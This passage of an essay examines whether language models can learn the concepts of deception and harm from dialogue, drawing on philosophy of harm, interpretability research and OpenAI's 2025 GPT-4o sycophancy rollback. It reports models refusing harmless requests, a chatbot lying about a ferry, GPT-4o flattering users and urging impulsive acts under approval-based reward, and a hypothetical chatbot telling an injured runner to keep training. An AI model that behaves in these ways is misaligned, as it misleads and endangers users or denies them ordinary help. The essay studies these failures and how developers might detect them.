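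One complaint could affect the rest of the conversation, but the model would need training on many complaints to keep a better concept of deception. Suppose developers collect 1,000 false answers that users objected to, of which 950 were errors and 50 were lies. If users can't tell the two apart and a fifth of them say "You lied", they will say it about 190 errors and ten lies. A model that learned the word from these accusations would apply it mostly to errors. Developers could do better by asking the model neutral questions before each conversation, as MASK does, to estimate what it believes, and combining its answers with what the user later says she believed. The doubts about MASK would apply to the resulting labels too.

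Complaints also leave out most successful deceptions because, as Berger notes, deception works only if nobody recognises it. If the chatbot had persuaded the user not to travel by falsely saying there was no ferry, she would probably have stayed at home and never written back. Novels and court reports describe many deceptions that worked, at least for a while, so a model may learn more about successful deception from its corpus than from its users.

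## How far dialogue can ground the concept of harm

If a ferry company's chatbot keeps a user at home by giving her a false timetable, it deceives her and may also harm her. It probably harms her if she misses her sister's wedding, but probably not if she was only mildly curious about the island. If externalists are right, the chatbot's word "harm" refers to harm in either case, because the chatbot inherited the word from people. But it needs a good concept of harm to tell the two cases apart. That means knowing what the user had at stake, and often what would have happened if it had answered differently.

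### Two accounts of harm

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg uses the standard legal view that harming people means setting back their interests. You have an interest in something if you stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. People have welfare interests in things they need whatever their goals are, such as health and enough money, and ulterior interests in the goals themselves, such as writing a book or raising a family. Wanting something badly isn't enough to create an interest. Football fans with no money on a match may long for their team to win, but a defeat disappoints them without harming them.

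The other account compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a precise version, on which an event e is harmful overall for a person S if and only if

S's well-being without e > S's well-being with e

"Without e" means the course of events that differs as little as possible from the actual one, except that e doesn't occur.

The two accounts give different results for one of Feinberg's own examples, which Perry (2003) examines at length in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. A careless taxi driver has an accident on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone aboard. Say the passenger's well-being was 100 before the accident and 80 after it, and would have been 0 if he had caught the plane. The accident set back his interest in a sound leg, but on Hanna's formula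 it didn't harm him overall, because 80 is more than 0.

Perry thinks this counts in favour of comparing people's condition with how it was before. Feinberg preferred to compare it with how it would have been otherwise, partly because of cases like that of a beauty pageant contestant whom somebody detains on the day she would have won a million dollars. She is no poorer than she was that morning, but it seems obvious that her captor has harmed her.

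The comparison also needs a baseline. In an example from *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. He is worse off than if she had, but she has only failed to benefit him. If she had a duty to give him the clubs, the natural baseline would be the world in which she did, and keeping them would count as harm. A chatbot's failure to warn a user about a dangerous combination of drugs could likewise be a harm if a pharmacy runs the chatbot, but only a missed benefit if the chatbot is meant for writing poems.

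Sometimes a second cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses Batman, who dies of a heart attack moments before a cannonball would have killed him. Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm, since he would have died anyway. The paper argues that settling such cases requires specifying what caused what.

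A model can learn all these arguments from text, since philosophers make them in writing. Applying them to a user is harder, because the model may not be able to tell from her words what she had at stake or what would have happened otherwise.

### Somebody else's injury

If a model has beliefs, it contains both the belief and the statement involved in any lie it tells. But the harm its advice causes happens to someone else, and may come weeks after the conversation ends. Whether language models have a welfare of their own is contested, so a model has no undisputed example of harm to itself that internal reflection could connect with the word.

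Harnad's castaway fell ill herself when she chose the wrong mushroom. A model that advised her by phone would receive word of the illness only if she wrote again, which she couldn't do if the mushroom killed her.

A doctor also relies on what patients tell her, but she can examine them and ask them to come back in two weeks. A text-only system can't examine anyone, but it might be able to follow up with them if its developers arranged it.

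### What users can tell a model

Suppose two users each write that they have broken a finger. One is a pianist with a concert next month, and the other is a retired teacher who can't do up his buttons. The model will have learned from its training corpus that pianists need their fingers, but it can learn only from the conversation that the first user is a pianist and cares about the concert.

How far the model should rely on the pianist's word depends on the kind of interest involved. Feinberg says people have a stake in their ultimate goals because they desire them, so she is probably the best authority on what the concert means to her. Her health is good for her whether she wants it or not, and she could easily be wrong about it. She knows her finger hurts, but she may think it is only bruised.

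Users can also argue about borderline cases. In another paper called *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) holds that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is slightly harmed, but the philosopher Seana Shiffrin disagrees. Rabenberg also thinks that a parent who orders a child out of the mud doesn't harm the child, however much the child objects. If a model calls a rent increase an inconvenience, the tenant can reply that she had to give up her nursing course to pay it. The model can then apply that reason to later cases. Printed arguments contain such reasons too, but in a conversation the model can ask about the cases it finds difficult.

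Dialogue seems to add most when users report the results of the model's advice. If a user says that a shelf the model told her to put up has fallen on her foot, she is giving it information that no earlier text could contain.

Many harms are never reported, though. Someone in hospital may not write to the chatbot about it, and someone whose savings disappear over ten years may never connect the loss with one conversation. Reports can also be wrong. A user may blame an antibiotic for a rash caused by a new washing powder, or leave out that she took twice the prescribed dose. The model can question her but can't examine the rash.

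Dialogue gives a language model less evidence of harm when the victim is not the user. Suppose a landlord asks for help with a letter that will get a family out before Christmas, then thanks the model. The family never sees the conversation, and the landlord has a reason to say that everything went well. A parent asking on a child's behalf is more likely to report harm, because Feinberg argues that anything that harms a child also harms a loving parent, which gives the parent a reason to come back and complain.

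### Morality as something people make by talking

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) would probably think that a model needs such reports less than this suggests. Their paper, *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, treats values as "social objects", which get their content from how people in a society connect them with other things. A child learns what "fair" means as adults link it with effort, reward and norms of behaviour, and then changes the concept slightly by using it. Because people can communicate only what they have in common, the shared concept leaves out much of what is particular to each person's experience. Everything people have written, taken together, is therefore a good model of their values, and a system trained on it picks up the same connections. On this view, a model doesn't need a body, and having one might even hinder it.

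Pock and colleagues conclude that a model grasps morality "in concept" before any post-training, and that post-training mostly narrows this grasp to the values of the people who carry it out. They admit that a corpus under-represents some communities, such as those with strong oral traditions. A model could therefore represent poorly what those communities count as a harm.

The argument is fairly convincing about social standards, such as whether an insult is a harm or only bad manners, but less convincing about injuries. Asbestos damaged people's lungs before anybody wrote that it did, and a model trained on the writing of that time would have shared the writers' mistake. People discovered the damage by examining lungs. A concept of harm that included only a society's opinions would not allow for such a discovery.

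### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a model might have learned only which requests to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether three small open models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, also represent harmfulness itself. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply.

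The most informative requests were those on which the models made mistakes, such as harmless questions that they refused. For each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless ones that it had answered. They then calculated which average the activations for a mistaken case, h, resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

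Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Harmless questions that a model went on to refuse mostly had negative scores at the end of the request, which grouped them with other harmless requests. Their scores were positive by the end of the formatting tokens, though in Llama 2 only in later layers. The activations therefore reflected first whether the request was harmful, and then whether the model was about to refuse it.

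The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the earlier position gives a "harmfulness direction", and the difference between refused and accepted requests at the later one gives a "refusal direction". In Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in the other two models.

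A further test distinguished the two directions by their effects. The researchers followed a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Since the harmfulness direction moved the model towards answering yes, it can't simply be a push towards refusing.

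This is good evidence that the models have a state that affects their judgments about harm. It is less clear that the state is about setbacks to people's interests. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful examples from collections of requests that a model should refuse, so a state that tracked requests for help with wrongdoing might have produced the same results. However, the harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than the refusal directions did, which suggests that the state includes some detail about what could go wrong.

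Innocent questions would make a better test. For example, the usual answer to a question about a painkiller could injure someone who also takes a blood thinner. Researchers could write pairs of questions that differ only in such a fact and check whether it changes the model's activation along the harmfulness direction.

### Good answers and good reasons

A model could also judge a case correctly because it has read about that case. The philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a roadmap in *Nature* for dealing with this problem, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter.

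They propose testing models on new dilemmas that can't have appeared in training. Each dilemma should come in several wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Testers should then vary both details that matter morally, such as whether a lie to your spouse protects a surprise party, and details that don't, such as whether you tell it on a Monday or a Tuesday. In the taxi case, a model's verdict could reasonably depend on whether the plane crashed, but not on the colour of the taxi.

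The group doesn't think a clever test can handle differences between cultures, and suggests that this may need an international effort to write separate evaluations. May doesn't believe that current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His view of the models is an opinion and not a finding, since he argues that suitable tests don't exist yet.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests and finds that they usually give a model a scenario with the morally relevant features already identified, and rarely check whether it notices missing information. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) adds that evaluations put too much weight on verdicts and too little on the reasoning behind them. Both problems matter for dialogue, because users don't mark the important facts and often leave them out. For example, a model with a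 good concept of harm should ask whether a user takes blood thinners before it recommends a painkiller.

### When users liked the wrong model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why in unusual detail. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

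OpenAI combines several reward signals in post-training, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and approval has 20%, the frank answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. With equal weights, the flattering one wins by 7 to 6.

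OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent this. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use, so it was unlikely to reveal a difference between what users liked and what was good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

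This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI also didn't report measuring how many people were harmed. But the episode shows that users' approval can reward behaviour that the developer considers bad for them.

### A sore shin

Suppose a runner tells a text-only chatbot that her shin hurts and asks whether she can keep training for a race. It says some soreness is normal and she can carry on if she tapes the leg. Delighted, she gives the answer a thumbs-up. But she has an early stress fracture, and two weeks later the bone breaks.

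| Time | What happens | What could reach training |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | She likes the answer | A reward for telling her to carry on |
| The next two weeks | The pain gets worse | Nothing, unless she writes again |
| Two weeks later | The bone breaks | Nothing, unless she reports it and developers connect the report with the earlier answer |

Suppose that 100 runners with the same symptoms get this pleasing answer, and another 100 get the cautious advice to rest and see a doctor. The pleasing answer gets 60 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, while the cautious one gets 30 and 20. Ten runners in the first group break a bone, and none in the second do. If the developers train the model only on these ratings, they reward the pleasing answer even though it led to the fractures.

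If all ten runners reported their fractures, each report would have to count for more than 4.5 thumbs to reverse the result, since 55 − 10 × 4.5 = 10. If only three did, each would have to count for more than 15. This weight can't be derived from the thumbs, and choosing it requires someone who already understands how much worse a broken leg is than an unwelcome answer.

On the selection account, a state represents whatever training kept it for tracking, which here would be whether a runner will welcome the answer when she reads it. Such a state could still carry some information about harm, because few people would approve of a cream that burned their skin within a minute. But it would respond only to harms that show up before the user gives feedback. If it were the model's whole concept of harm, the model would miss harms that show up later, such as the fracture.

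Rewards for pleasing answers needn't determine the model's whole concept of harm. The corpus contains plenty about stress fractures, and other rewards may favour safe advice. The model could have a good concept of harm and still give the pleasing answer, much as Zhao's models could refuse questions that their earlier activations grouped with harmless ones. Developers could check by asking the model, in a neutral conversation, what a runner with symptoms of a stress fracture should do. If it recommended rest there but told the runner to keep running, the fault would lie in how it used the concept.

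Even if she reports the fracture, nobody knows whether the advice harmed her in Hanna's sense, because she was keen on the race and might have run no matter what the chatbot told her. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026) summarises an argument by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student there, that this difficulty is very common. He says that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without it nor true that the victim wouldn't have been.

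Developers could still estimate the effect across many users. When they don't know which of two answers is safer, they could give each to a random half of the people who ask, and write to all of them two weeks later. If 10 in 100 runners had a fracture after one answer and 4 in 100 after the other, the first answer probably led to about six more fractures per 100 runners, though nobody could say which fractures it caused. OpenAI's trial already compared groups of users, so developers would mainly need to add a later question about how those users were. The answers would still come only from users, so the landlord could report that his letter had worked perfectly and leave out any harm to the person who received it.
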